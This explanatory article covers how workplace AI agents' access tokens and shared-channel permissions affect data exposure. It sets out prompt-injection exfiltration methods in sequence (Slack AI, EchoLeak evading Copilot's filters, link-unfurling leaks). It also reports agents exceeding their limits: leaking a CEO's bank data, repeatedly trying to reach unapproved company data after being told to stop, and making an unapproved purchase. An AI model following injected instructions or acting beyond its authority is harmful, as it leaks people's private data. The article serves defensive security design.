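2. Maya selects the refund rules, and Google returns the document's identifier to the app.
3. The app gives the identifier to the model, which requests a tool for reading that file.
4. The app sends the request to Google with Maya's token, and Google returns the text.

The file-reading tool on Google's Drive MCP server can work this way. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the tool requires any one of three scopes, including drive.file. With that scope alone, the agent uses Maya's identity but can open only one of the 2,000 files. If a complaint contained an instruction to read a payroll spreadsheet that Maya had never selected or opened with the app, the token wouldn't give the agent access to it.

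However, drive.file limits which files an app can access more than what it can do with them. The app can manage the selected files as well as view them, so Maya's agent could rewrite the refund rules when she only wanted it to read them. The drive.readonly scope prevents changes but covers all 2,000 files. No scope in Google's list gives an app read-only access to just the files a person has picked.

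Developers can also lose the benefit of drive.file by following the standard setup. Google tells them to add both drive.readonly and drive.file when they configure the Drive server. The agent can then search everything Maya can open, which helps if she can't remember where a document is, but choosing one file no longer limits what the agent can read. By contrast, Google doesn't let desktop and mobile apps that use the Picker combine drive.file with any other scope in the same request.

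A company can also limit an agent's access. By default, agents in Google Workspace can request access to all Google data, but administrators can restrict an agent to scopes they specify.

Gmail has scopes that narrow access by action instead. With gmail.send, an app can send email as the person but can't read the mailbox. Slack's chat:write works similarly on a user token, but Slack has no history scope like drive.file. Its nearest equivalent is the workflow form in which a person selects a channel, and that form uses a type of bot token. How narrow a user token can be therefore depends on the scopes each service offers.

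### Reading with one token and writing with another

Some agents use both types of token. OpenClaw, for example, accepts an optional user token alongside its bot token. If someone supplies one, OpenClaw prefers it for reading, such as fetching history and searching. It uses the bot token to post, edit and delete messages. It can write with the user token only if someone has turned off a read-only setting and no bot token is available.

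Maya's agent could then read all 462 of her conversations and answer questions about channels that nobody had invited the bot to join. It would post under its own name, so her team could tell its messages from hers. This compromise removes most of the risk of impersonation.

The agent can still read as much as before, though, and it can pass on what it reads. Suppose a hidden instruction tells it to find a message about redundancies in Maya's direct messages and post it in #support-triage. Slack lets the agent read the message because Maya can, and lets the bot post it because the bot belongs to the channel. Neither check covers whether the channel's members could read the original. The bot could also send the message privately to an employee.

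OpenClaw's read-only setting is also weaker than a missing scope, because OpenClaw, rather than Slack, enforces it. The typical user scopes in OpenClaw's Slack guide allow reading and searching but not posting, so Slack would reject posts made with such a token. If the token also had chat:write, only OpenClaw's setting would prevent the agent from posting as Maya, and the setting wouldn't stop a thief who copied the token and used it elsewhere.

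OpenClaw's example configuration has one user token. If that token is Maya's, the agent reads with her access even when Tom asks the question, so he may get a different answer than he would with his own token.

Slack's instructions for connecting OpenClaw call for a bot token but no user token, so anyone who adds a user token is choosing to widen what the agent can read.

CodeRabbit's agent normally uses the permissions of the installed app and receives user scopes only when a person connects their own Slack account. The company calls this an "explicit escalation path". People who don't need the agent to act for them don't have to give it a token.

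Slack's sample app reverses OpenClaw's arrangement. By default, its bot token has the four history scopes, while its user token can write messages and canvases but can't read message history. An agent built this way could post as Maya, which brings back the risk of impersonation. But if the bot belonged only to #support-intake and #support-triage, a hidden instruction couldn't make the agent retrieve her conversations about pay.

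## How does an agent misuse access that it was properly given?

An agent can do a lot of harm with a token that works exactly as its developer intended, even if nobody steals the token and every permission check returns the right answer. Sometimes an outsider plants an instruction in the material the agent reads, and sometimes the agent makes a mistake. Two agents can also do something together that neither could do alone, even when each has sensibly limited access.

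### The Slack AI flaw of August 2024

Slack AI was a feature that answered employees' questions from the messages in their workspace. On 14 August 2024 PromptArmor, a security company, told Slack that one employee could use the feature to get secrets out of another's private channels. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a test that went like this:

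1. A developer keeps an API key, a string that works much like an access token, in a private channel that has no other members.
2. An attacker with an ordinary account in the same workspace creates a public channel, which nobody else joins. The attacker posts a message there that mentions the key and contains an instruction for the model.
3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. Both messages match the question, so Slack AI gives both to the model.
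4. The model follows the attacker's instruction. It displays what looks like an error message, with a link for signing in again, and it puts the key into the link's web address.
5. The developer clicks the link, and the browser sends the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker didn't need to know where the key was or what kind of secret the developer had stored. The developer had little chance of noticing the attack, because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source and the attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results. In a second test, Slack AI included a phishing link in its answer to a question about a manager's messages. It cited the attacker's channel that time, and PromptArmor thought the difference was largely chance.

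Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that, by design, any member of a workspace can search its public channels. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch that day. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific" and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' data.

Slack was right that the search had followed its rules, since the developer was entitled to read both messages. But Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took Slack's reply as a sign that the company didn't yet understand the problem. That seems fair, because the rules only controlled who could read each message and didn't limit what a model would do after reading the two together.

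According to Willison, Slack AI searched whatever the person asking could access, so it had roughly the reach of a user token with broad search scopes. A bot confined to #support-intake and #support-triage couldn't have found the key. It also wouldn't have read the attacker's message, which Slack AI found only because it searched all public channels. Wide read access therefore creates two risks, since each extra channel may contain data worth stealing or an attacker's instructions for stealing it.

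In January 2026 Slack began releasing a new version of Slackbot, its built-in assistant, which answers questions using conversations, documents and connected services. IT Brew's *How a new Slackbot might help IT* (2026) reports that, according to Slack's chief executive, Slackbot can retrieve only what the user's credentials permit. This rule should stop Tom, the salesman, from reading #support-triage through Slackbot. It wouldn't by itself have stopped the 2024 attack, because the person who asked for the key owned it.

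The attacker in PromptArmor's report needed an account in the workspace. But on the day of the report, Slack AI began to use uploaded files too, and PromptArmor warned, without having tested it, that an instruction hidden in a PDF could come from someone with no account. Maya's agent is exposed to instructions from outsiders from its first day, because customers write the complaints it reads.

### Data that leaves without a click

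The attack in PromptArmor's test required the developer to click a link. Researchers have since found attacks on workplace assistants that leak data without a click.

The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and chats. The security company Aim Security discovered it, and Microsoft published an advisory in June 2025. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. Copilot later retrieved the email, followed the instructions in it, collected other data it could reach, and encoded that data in a web request that the attacker could observe.

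Microsoft had defences against this, but according to *EchoLeak* (2025), a study of the case, the attack evaded a filter meant to catch injected instructions and another that removed suspicious links. Copilot also refused to load content from unknown web domains, but a Microsoft Teams preview function on a permitted domain would fetch an outside address on request, and the attack used it to send the data to the attacker's server.

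Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attack on a customer.

The data came from the victim's own Copilot session, so the attack relied on a user's access. If the assistant could have opened only the email it was processing, it could have leaked very little. Removing its permission to send messages would not have stopped the leak, because the data left in a web request.

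A similar flaw turned up in January 2026 in Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a single malicious email led the assistant to send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. Willison traced the leak to a rule that let the app load images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. Forms can store data sent to it in a web address. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw. Here too the assistant had one person's access, in this case to an inbox. Summarizing recent mail doesn't require access to years of it, so limiting access by date would have reduced the loss but not prevented it.

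The case closest to Maya's involves a Slack MCP server that Anthropic published as an example when it introduced MCP. It is a different program from the server Slack now runs. When someone posts a link, Slack normally fetches the page to show a preview, a process it calls unfurling. If an agent posts a link whose address contains private data, the fetch sends that data to whoever owns the linked site. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, described the general danger, and the blog's later *Security Advisory* reported it in Anthropic's server.

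Suppose Maya's agent used that server. A hidden instruction in a customer's complaint gets the agent to add a link to the end of the summary it posts in #support-triage. The link's address includes another customer's contract terms. When Slack fetches the page to build a preview, it sends those terms to the attacker, perhaps before anyone on Maya's team has read the summary. The agent posted only in its assigned private channel, where everyone was allowed to know the terms.

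The type of token makes no difference to this attack, because Slack by default previews links from both people and apps. Limiting access does help, because an agent that can read fewer channels has less to put in the link, and an agent without chat:write can't post one. The simplest remedy is to turn off previews with the unfurl_links and unfurl_media settings in the code that posts the message, although a person could still click the link.

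VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Anthropic had already stopped maintaining the server, and Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (2025) lists no fixed version, so anyone who still runs it has to fix it themselves.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Each of these attacks depended on three conditions: the assistant could read private data, it read text written by someone untrustworthy, and data had a way to leave. If any one of these conditions is missing, the theft fails.

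This mix is nicknamed the "lethal trifecta", a term that Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* quotes in its account of an agent built with OpenClaw. The agent had instructions never to share passwords, but it posted them, along with usernames, API keys and entire chat histories, in a WhatsApp group and on a public website. An instruction to keep a secret is only more text that influences the model's output, so it doesn't remove any of the three conditions.

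Maya's agent meets all of them with either token. In the table's example, the bot belongs to her two channels and can read both, and the user token has all four history scopes. Both tokens have chat:write.

| Condition | Bot token | Maya's user token |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | #support-triage, and customers' complaints in #support-intake | 12 private channels, 150 direct-message conversations and 300 public channels |
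| Untrusted text | Customers' complaints | Customers' complaints, and anything that anyone has posted or sent where Maya can read it |
| A way out | Posts in two channels, direct messages to individuals, link previews | Posts and direct messages in Maya's name, link previews |

With the bot token, much less data could be stolen, but theft is still possible. To prevent it entirely, the company would have to remove one of the conditions that allow it, and it can't remove the untrusted text because the agent's job is to read complaints.

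Removing the groups:history scope would stop the bot from reading the private data in #support-triage. But the bot could still read #support-intake, which is full of other customers' names, orders and complaints, and a malicious customer might well want those.

Limiting where the agent can send data is more promising, but how well this works depends on the token. Suppose the application lets the agent post only in #support-triage, and only plain text without links. The application's own code would have to enforce this limit. With the bot token, the agent can read only two channels, which every employee in #support-triage can already read, so a hidden instruction could not make it reveal their contents to anyone new. With Maya's user token, the same instruction could make the agent post her direct messages about pay, and the limit would keep them from an outside attacker but not from her team.

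These disclosures show that the attacks can work, but they don't show how often. PromptArmor wrote of a "high likelihood" that Slack AI would follow a malicious instruction and gave no figure. Even a low rate is a problem for an agent that reads messages from strangers all day. If each malicious complaint had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

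1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. That treats the attempts as independent, which they wouldn't quite be, since a trick that fails once may fail every time. On the other hand, a determined attacker would vary the wording.

### A bank statement in the company Slack

No attacker was involved in the case of Shane Mac, chief executive of the start-up XMTP Labs. He had been using Grok Bot, an always-on agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, since August 2026. According to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* story, he had one agent named "Personal CFO" with read-only access to his bank accounts and another named "Chief of Staff" with access to his company's Slack.

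In October Mac wrote on X that an agent had posted his bank balances in the company Slack under his name. When Mac told the agent that it had used the executives' channel, it offered to check and delete the post (Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*). The post, a monthly financial audit, showed his current and savings accounts, the costs of a building project, including its septic tank drains, and his payments for Netflix and car insurance. Other executives could see it for about two hours, according to the Austrian news site Heute, which cited the German site t3n.

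The published explanations differ. Mint reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and quotes Mac as saying that it "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". In Heute's version, the finance agent had no access to Slack but could message an agent that did, and that second agent judged that a report from a "CFO" belonged in the executives' channel. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) points to the cloud computer that the agents shared. These explanations could all be true. The shared computer may have let the agents exchange the report, and the second agent may then have picked the wrong group.

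Mac also said that nobody had asked for the post. This seems slightly inconsistent with his remark about an ambiguous instruction, unless he meant the standing instruction that Heute describes, to summarise his finances every month and send him the result. Grok Bot can start work without a new request. In another case, Cybernews' *Told four times to stop, Grok tried to open Gmail and Slack* reports that two Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts to reach company data that their owners hadn't approved, and that a gateway blocked them all.

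Some of Mac's precautions were good. Read-only access meant that the finance agent couldn't move his money. But read-only access still puts confidential information at risk, though people tend to treat it as harmless, because a leak requires only that something read the data and something else pass it on.

With a bot token, the post would have appeared under the agent's own name. Mac's colleagues would have known that software had written it, but they would still have seen his balances. Keeping the bot out of the executives' channel would have prevented this post, but an agent called "Chief of Staff" probably has legitimate business there, and Slack's permissions apply to the channel, not to the subject of a message.

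This case doesn't meet all three conditions for theft either. The agent had private data and a way to send it to the wrong people, but there was no untrusted text. A company can still have this kind of accident even if it carefully shields its agents from outsiders' messages.

Mint describes smaller mistakes by other people's agents, two of which involve similar weaknesses. One woman's agent normally sent her a link to approve before it bought anything with a credit card. But the approval step didn't cover the store credit she had from a returned swimsuit, and the agent bought a bikini that she says she never approved. Another woman used Meta's agent, Muse, to organise her son's birthday party, and it counted two invited children with the same first name as one child.

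Confusion over names is easy to guard against in Slack, because an application can use a channel's identifier instead of its name. If Maya's developer writes the identifier of #support-triage into the code, the model never has to choose between that channel and another with a similar name. This works for an agent with one fixed job, but a general assistant like Mac's has to choose its audience each time.

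### Two agents, each within its limits

If Heute's account is right, Mac had separated his finances from his work about as well as permissions could. The finance agent couldn't post in Slack, and nothing suggests that the Slack agent could open his bank accounts. A reviewer of either agent alone would have found little to object to.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege has a general weakness because agents can pass information to one another, trigger one another's work and approve one another's requests. Parisel proposes a second rule, least autonomy, which limits what an agent can do in combination with all the other agents it can influence.

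To apply the rule, a security engineer first draws the organisation's systems as a tree, with the whole organisation at the top and individual resources at the bottom. Two resources are close together if they share a low branch and far apart if they meet only at the top. Parisel's measure of the distance is

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources (the top has depth 0) and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity.

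The calculation works the same way for Mac's accounts, even though they aren't all part of one organisation. Suppose the tree divides at the top into "personal" and "company", with the bank one level below "personal", Slack one level below "company", and the individual accounts and channels below those. Let F be 1.75, a value Parisel uses for highly sensitive resources. Two Slack channels meet at Slack, and two bank accounts meet at the bank. D is 2 in both cases, so the distance is 1.75 ÷ 32, or about 0.055. A bank account and a Slack channel meet only at the top, where D is 0, so the distance is 1.75 ÷ 2, or 0.875.

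The engineer then sets a maximum distance between any two things that one agent can do. Parisel's worked example uses 0.5.

| Agent | Greatest distance | Within the 0.5 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal CFO alone | 0.055 | Yes |
| Chief of Staff alone | 0.055 | Yes |
| Either agent, once the two can exchange messages | 0.875 | No |

The last row follows from Parisel's counting method, which adds everything an agent can do to the list of any other agent that can influence it. Both of Mac's agents therefore have "read the bank accounts" and "post in Slack" on their lists, though nobody gave either agent both permissions.

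Least autonomy also requires someone to explicitly approve each significant link between agents. Some pairings fail even with approval, such as when one agent can influence the agent that approves its access. Parisel calls these pairings collusion, but they don't require intent. One agent might be passing on an instruction it found in an email.

The argument rests on strong assumptions. Parisel treats any direct message link between two agents as influence in both directions, because even a one-way request brings back a reply, which may contain an injected instruction. He also counts everything the other agent can do, whether or not it would ever do so on request. The result is a worst case, and he is clear that it doesn't show that any data moved. In a company where 50 agents can all message one another, every agent would inherit the access of the other 49, and nearly all of them would probably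 fail. That may be a fair warning, but an administrator can't use it to decide which links to cut first.

The result also depends heavily on how the engineer draws the tree, because the mathematics makes the engineer's judgement explicit but can't correct it. If Mac had put his bank and his company's Slack together on a branch called "Shane's accounts", one level below the top, the distance between an account and a channel would fall to 1.75 ÷ 8, or about 0.22, and both agents would meet the 0.5 limit.

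The basic point holds despite these objections, and it applies to Slack more directly than Mac's case suggests, because agents don't need a private connection to each other. Parisel also counts two agents as linked if one can write something that the other can read, as in a Slack channel. Suppose the finance team adds its own agent to #support-triage to issue the refunds Maya's team approves there. A customer who hides an instruction in a complaint might get Maya's agent to post a line that looks like an approved refund, and the finance agent might pay it. This could happen even though nobody has connected the two agents, Maya's agent has no access to the payment system, and the finance agent never reads #support-intake.

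With bot tokens, an administrator can at least look for such links by opening a channel's member list and working out what the bots there could do together. This is harder with user tokens. If the finance agent read #support-triage with the token of a finance employee who belongs to the channel, the member list would show the employee but not the agent.

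## Whose permissions should apply when several people share one agent?

Suppose a finance chief lets an agent answer questions in a chat channel using the chief's own access to company systems. The chief can open salary records, but most channel members can't. If someone asks about next year's budget, the agent may look up the salaries and post them in the channel. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, uses a similar case to show a gap in OAuth. OAuth was designed for programs that act for one person, but an agent in a channel serves many people at once. South reported that no popular protocol supported shared agents.

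Maya's company could have the same problem in #eng-budget, a private channel where three people plan spending on engineers. These three people have different access to a payroll file and to a code repository, which stores the company's software and records who changed it.

| Member | Can open the payroll file | Can open the code repository |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, finance analyst | Yes | No |
| Leon, engineer | No | Yes |
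| Nadia, chief operating officer | Yes | Yes |

Someone in #eng-budget, a channel with three members, asks the agent what the company pays the engineers who rewrote its billing system. The repository shows who did the work, and the payroll file shows what they earn. The agent could use the permissions of the person who asked, permissions an administrator has set for the channel, or only those that all three members share.

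### Reading and showing are separate decisions

Someone has to decide both what the agent may read for a request and who may see the answer. Anyone who can read the place where the agent posts will be able to see it. Workplace apps mostly check only whether the agent may read the data, so Slack would accept the agent's post in #eng-budget even if Leon, who can read that channel, isn't allowed to know what the post says.

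A developer might hope that the model could judge whose permissions should apply. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on serving several people at once. In one task, the model guarded confidential information, such as a salary database, that some simulated users were entitled to see and others tried to get by falsely claiming authorisation or playing a role. A privacy score measured how well the model withheld information from unauthorised users, and a utility score measured how well it served authorised ones.

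GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, so it often failed people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 balanced the two better, scoring 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. Newer models may do better, but even a low rate of leaks is serious when the secret is everyone's pay and colleagues can keep asking. Yang and colleagues conclude that something outside the model should check authorisation.

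*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) describes software that works out each user's permissions before it calls a model, then gives each user a separate session containing only what that user may see. The software also scans every draft for restricted words and figures, and replaces any draft that contains them with a refusal. Four models using this software kept the information private under every attack in Yang's access-control test, and their utility scores rose too.

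However, Harness-MU writes a separate reply to each person. In #eng-budget, Priya, Leon and Nadia all read the same message, so someone still has to choose whose permissions determine what it contains.

### The asker's permissions

An agent that reads with the asker's permissions gives each person what they could have found themselves, as Maya and Tom's agent did with their user tokens. Alation's *Security and permissions* describes a Slack assistant that works the same way when finding and querying company data.

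In #eng-budget, only Nadia would get a full answer. Leon would learn which engineers rewrote the billing system but not what they earn, and Priya would get the payroll figures but couldn't find out which engineers' pay to look at.

Girouard, in *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent*, describes a sample agent built on this principle by Keycard, a company that sells identity software for agents. It handles a request in four steps:

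1. Slack tells the application which user sent the message.
2. The application matches that Slack user to a Keycard account, which the person has connected beforehand.
3. For each resource, Keycard considers the agent, the person and the resource together. If it approves, it issues a credential that expires within minutes and covers only what that person may access.
4. The application gives the model a tool for each resource that Keycard approved. When Leon asks, the model has no payroll tool at all.

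This limits the damage from prompt injection. The sample agent puts up to 200 earlier messages from the thread into the prompt, and anyone in the channel could have planted an instruction in them. Such an instruction can make the agent read the payroll file when Nadia asks a question, but not when Leon does.

Per-user access also takes work to set up, because each person has to connect each service. Forty people using six services could need 240 connections, compared with six for an agent that has its own account in each. Attackers can also target the step that matches Slack users to accounts. In an early version of Keycard's agent, someone could forge the link that people used to connect their accounts. If an attacker sent a forged link to a colleague who then logged in, the agent would treat the attacker's requests as the colleague's. Keycard fixed this by signing the link's contents.

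The main objection is that other people in the channel may lack the asker's permissions. When Nadia asks about the billing engineers, the agent correctly reads both sources for her, then posts the engineers' pay where Leon can see it. PromptQL, whose Slack agent also uses the asker's permissions, calls a channel "a conversation boundary, not a permission boundary" and advises people to ask sensitive questions in a direct message. That helps if the asker can tell in advance that a question is sensitive. But the agent chooses its own sources, so even a harmless-looking question about the department's budget could lead it to the payroll file.

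When an agent runs a scheduled task, such as posting a spending report in #eng-budget every Monday, there is no requester whose permissions it could use. Girouard proposes giving the agent its own identity for scheduled work and using the requester's identity for everything else.

### The channel's permissions

Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent for Slack released in June 2026, uses permissions that belong to the channel. It has its own account in each connected system, and everyone in a channel gets the same capabilities.

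Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons for no longer giving an agent the permissions of the person who asked. Agents now schedule tasks and respond to events long after that person has logged off, and several people may steer the same task. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Jordan asks the agent for a summary of launch preparations, and Sam tells it in the same thread to add some suppliers' quotes. Neither person's permissions are obviously right for the combined job.

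If the agent in #eng-budget doesn't hold Nadia's credentials, nobody there can use it to get into her private documents. People can also predict what the agent can do, because its access doesn't change with each speaker.

An administrator sets this access by putting credentials and other settings into a bundle and attaching it at one of three levels: all of the company's Slack, one workspace, or one channel. Each channel inherits whatever the administrator attaches above it. Suppose the company calendar is in a bundle for all of Slack, the support-ticket system is in one for Maya's workspace, and the code repository is in one for #eng-budget. The agent can then use all three in #eng-budget, but only the calendar and the tickets in #support-triage.

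According to Anthropic, access granted at a lower level adds to what a channel inherits and can't remove any of it. If the administrator had attached the repository to the whole workspace, they couldn't withdraw it from #support-triage alone, although they could turn the agent off there. Credentials are a partial exception. When two levels each have a credential for the same service, the agent uses the one closest to the channel, so an administrator could give a channel a weaker one. Nearly every channel therefore gets at least the access attached at the top level, so a careful administrator would attach little there.

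Each private channel has a separate identity, while a workspace's public channels share one. The agent's notes from a private channel stay in that channel, but it can save notes from a public channel and read them across the workspace.

Anthropic warns administrators that in most workspaces anyone can join a public channel, so any employee can get the access in a bundle attached to one. It also warns that if they attach a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern, anyone who can rename a channel can give it that bundle by making its name match.

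Information can also leave a channel through the agent. Members can ask it to post in another public channel that it belongs to, where the audience may be far larger. Anthropic adds a line to such posts showing where they came from and on whose behalf they were made, which helps colleagues trace a leak but doesn't prevent one.

The agent's "own" access may also come from a person. *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), by the security company Tenable, found that for services such as Google Drive, a bundle reuses the credential of the administrator or owner who connected it. If that person connected their everyday account, everyone in a channel could end up using a senior employee's access, much as in South's example of the finance chief.

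### What members can reach through a shared agent

Anthropic concedes the main objection to this model, which is that a channel member who can't open a repository can ask the agent to read it if the channel's settings include that repository. Anthropic calls this "unusual" but thinks it necessary for agents that work by themselves and serve whole teams.

In #eng-budget, an administrator who attached the repository would give Priya access to code she can't open herself. Attaching the payroll file would likewise give access to Leon, who can't open it directly. Each could get the information by asking the agent, without tricking it or waiting for it to make a mistake.

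Anthropic's reply is that administrators can limit each channel's access to what its least-privileged member should have. This works well when members can be ranked so that each person can open everything the person below can. But #eng-budget has no least-privileged member, because Priya and Leon each have access to something the other lacks. The administrator would have to leave out both the payroll file and the repository, and then the agent couldn't answer the question even for Nadia.

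By default, anyone in a channel can use the agent, but on its Enterprise plan Anthropic also lets administrators restrict it to certain roles. According to Anthropic, people without one of those roles can't give the agent tasks, and it treats their replies in a thread as background. They can still read its answers, so if the channel had both sources and only Nadia could ask, Leon would still see his colleagues' pay.

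Security companies have criticised the model for ignoring the asker. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* argues that a company can't enforce rules based on who asked, and that access set once for a channel persists until someone changes it. Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* points out that channel membership now replaces access decisions that identity teams used to review for each user, group or role. Both companies sell access-control products, so they have an interest in finding gaps, but the point about membership is fair. Someone who adds a colleague to #eng-budget to discuss one invoice probably doesn't think of this as granting access to a repository.

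Anthropic plans an optional check that would let the agent act only when both the channel's settings and the asker's own permissions allow it. Priya could then no longer use the agent to read the repository. But if the channel also gave the agent access to the payroll file, Nadia's question would pass both checks and Leon would read the answer, because the planned check doesn't consider the permissions of other people who see the reply.

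### Direct messages and personal connectors

Claude Tag uses the asker's permissions in one-to-one direct messages. If Nadia has connected a Claude account and messages the agent privately, the agent works with the tools on that account and can open whatever she can. Only Nadia receives the answer, so the asker and the audience have the same permissions.

In a group direct message, the agent again uses its own accounts, with the access an administrator has set for the workspace and for all of Slack. If Priya, Leon and Nadia moved their discussion to a group direct message, the agent would lose access to anything attached only to #eng-budget.

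Anthropic has since made the channel rule less strict as well. Claude Tag can now use a person's own connectors, which are links from their Claude account to tools such as email, for a task that the person requests in a channel. The person first sees a private prompt with three choices, which Anthropic describes as follows:

- Allow: the agent uses the connectors and posts results directly, unless an automatic check finds something that looks sensitive. It then shows the result to the asker first.
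- Allow with review: the asker sees and approves every result before the agent posts it.
- Don't allow: the agent doesn't use the person's connectors for this request.

People can save either form of approval for future tasks. Only the asker's own requests can use the connectors, so if Leon replied in Nadia's thread asking for more salary figures, the agent would handle his request with the channel's access.

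The automatic check looks for categories such as pay, health information and secret keys, but it doesn't test whether other people in the channel have the same access as the asker. It would probably hold back the engineers' pay until Nadia approved it. It might let through a description of how the billing code works, which Priya isn't supposed to see. It could also hold back a pay figure that everyone in the channel already knows.

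Enterprise administrators can require people to review every result. They can manage individual connectors but can't turn off personal connectors in channels altogether. A company that chose Claude Tag to keep personal access out of shared channels no longer has that guarantee.

### The overlap of everyone's permissions

On paper, the safest rule is that the agent may use only what every reader could open. For #eng-budget, the overlap is:

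Priya {payroll} ∩ Leon {repository} ∩ Nadia {payroll, repository} = nothing

The agent can't reveal anything to someone who lacks access to it, regardless of who asks or what hidden instructions the model receives. But it can't use either source, even though two of the three members can open each one. It could use the repository if Priya left the channel, or the payroll file if Leon left instead.

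South notes that agents lack a standardised way to respect this overlap. Systems that make fine-grained permission decisions could work it out, but South expects complications in any implementation. To use 25 documents in a channel of 20 people, the application might need 500 checks of whether a given person can open a given document. It would also need permission to look up other people's access, which is itself sensitive information.

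The overlap in members' permissions can shrink quickly as a channel grows. If each member had a 90% chance of being able to open a given document, and the chances were independent, there would be a 73% chance that all three members of a small channel could open it (0.9^3). In a channel of 20, that would fall to 12% (0.9^20). People on the same team tend to have similar permissions, so the true figure would usually be higher, but adding one outsider can still remove most of what a team's agent could use.

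Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, applies a version of the rule to an agent's memory. Such an agent may learn a fact in one conversation and repeat it in another. Liu's system therefore labels each remembered item with the people who were present when the agent recorded it. It adds the item to a later prompt only if

V ⊆ A

where V is the set of people who can see the current conversation and A is the set of people on the item's label. Suppose Nadia's personal agent learns about a pay rise in a conversation with her and Priya. It can use the fact when it next talks to either or both of them, but not in #eng-budget, because Leon wasn't there. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public information.

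In 79 invented scenarios, including attempts to pry and to plant false memories, no forbidden fact entered a prompt. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the design, because the program compares two lists of people and doesn't rely on a model's judgement. The scenarios therefore give little evidence of how often the rule would frustrate people in real use. Liu accepts that the rule will sometimes withhold too much. For example, the agent couldn't mention the pay rise in front of Leon even if he had heard about it separately.

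Changes in membership cause another problem. If Priya leaves #eng-budget, the agent can correctly post details from the repository for Leon and Nadia, but a finance analyst who joins the next day can scroll back and read that post. Unless the application deletes old answers whenever someone joins, the overlap accounts only for the people who were in the channel when the agent posted.

Copilot for Teams group chats, a feature in public preview, has a partial version of this check. Copilot finds information with the asker's permissions. According to Microsoft, it posts the answer automatically if it came from the web or if everyone in the chat can open the sources. Otherwise, it shows the answer privately to the asker, who can decide whether to post it.

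If Nadia asked about the billing engineers in such a chat, she would see the answer before the others did and learn that some of them couldn't open its sources. She could still approve it too hastily, but Claude Tag's check for sensitive content doesn't give her that warning at all. An asker can also have good reason to approve, as Nadia may be entitled to tell Leon one total from a file he can't open.

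Agents that people create in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, have a similar review step when someone adds them to Teams. If the asker shares an answer, the post names that person as the reviewer. The agents don't answer in chats or channels that include guests or people from outside the company, according to Microsoft's *Share an agent from SharePoint in Teams*.

These products go further than Keycard's sample agent, which had no complete audience check when Girouard wrote about it in August 2026. Girouard also had not seen any company demonstrate such a check that kept working as people joined and left a channel. A buyer could test this by asking the agent the same question before and after someone with less access joins the channel.

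### How Slack's search narrows with the audience

Slack has an easier way to approximate the overlap. Its Real-time Search API lets an app search Slack for material relevant to a user's question, and the results depend partly on where the user asked it. Slack (2026) replaced the single search:read scope with a separate scope for each type of material, so an app can now search public channels without also having permission to search private ones.

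| Scope | What the app can search | Bot token | User token |
|---|---|---|---|
| search:read.public | Public channels | Yes | Yes |
| search:read.private | Private channels | No | Yes |
| search:read.mpim | Group direct messages | No | Yes |
| search:read.im | One-to-one direct messages | No | Yes |
| search:read.files | Files, in the types of conversation that the other scopes cover | Yes | Yes |
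| search:read.users | People in the workspace | Yes | Yes |

A bot must send a code called an action_token with each search. Slack supplies the code when someone messages or mentions the app, and it ties the search to that person's message. A search with a user token doesn't require one.

Slack then narrows the results according to the place. Suppose Maya's agent has a user token with scopes for all four conversation types.

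| Where Maya asks | What the search covers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service connected to Slack | Everything she can read | 462 |
| #support-triage, a private channel | That channel and all public channels | 301 |
| #support-intake, a public channel | All public channels | 300 |
| A channel shared with another company | That channel only | 1 |

In #support-intake, the search leaves out Maya's private channels and direct messages, even though her token covers them. Any employee can open a public channel, and everyone in #support-triage can read that channel. So the results include only what every employee in the channel can see, and Slack doesn't have to compare anyone's permissions.

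The method is coarse. If Priya, Leon and Nadia all belonged to another private channel about contractors, a search from #eng-budget would leave it out, even though all three can read it. This is probably acceptable for most teams because the rule still works when people join or leave.

A shared agent's answers can expose information to guests, who are people such as contractors whom a company lets into only some of its channels. Slack doesn't allow guests to use apps with its AI features, but a guest in #support-intake could still read an answer that the agent posted there for Maya, including details from public channels that the guest can't open. Anthropic is stricter. By default, its Claude Tag doesn't answer in channels with guests, and even if an administrator allows it to, it won't search the workspace from those channels.

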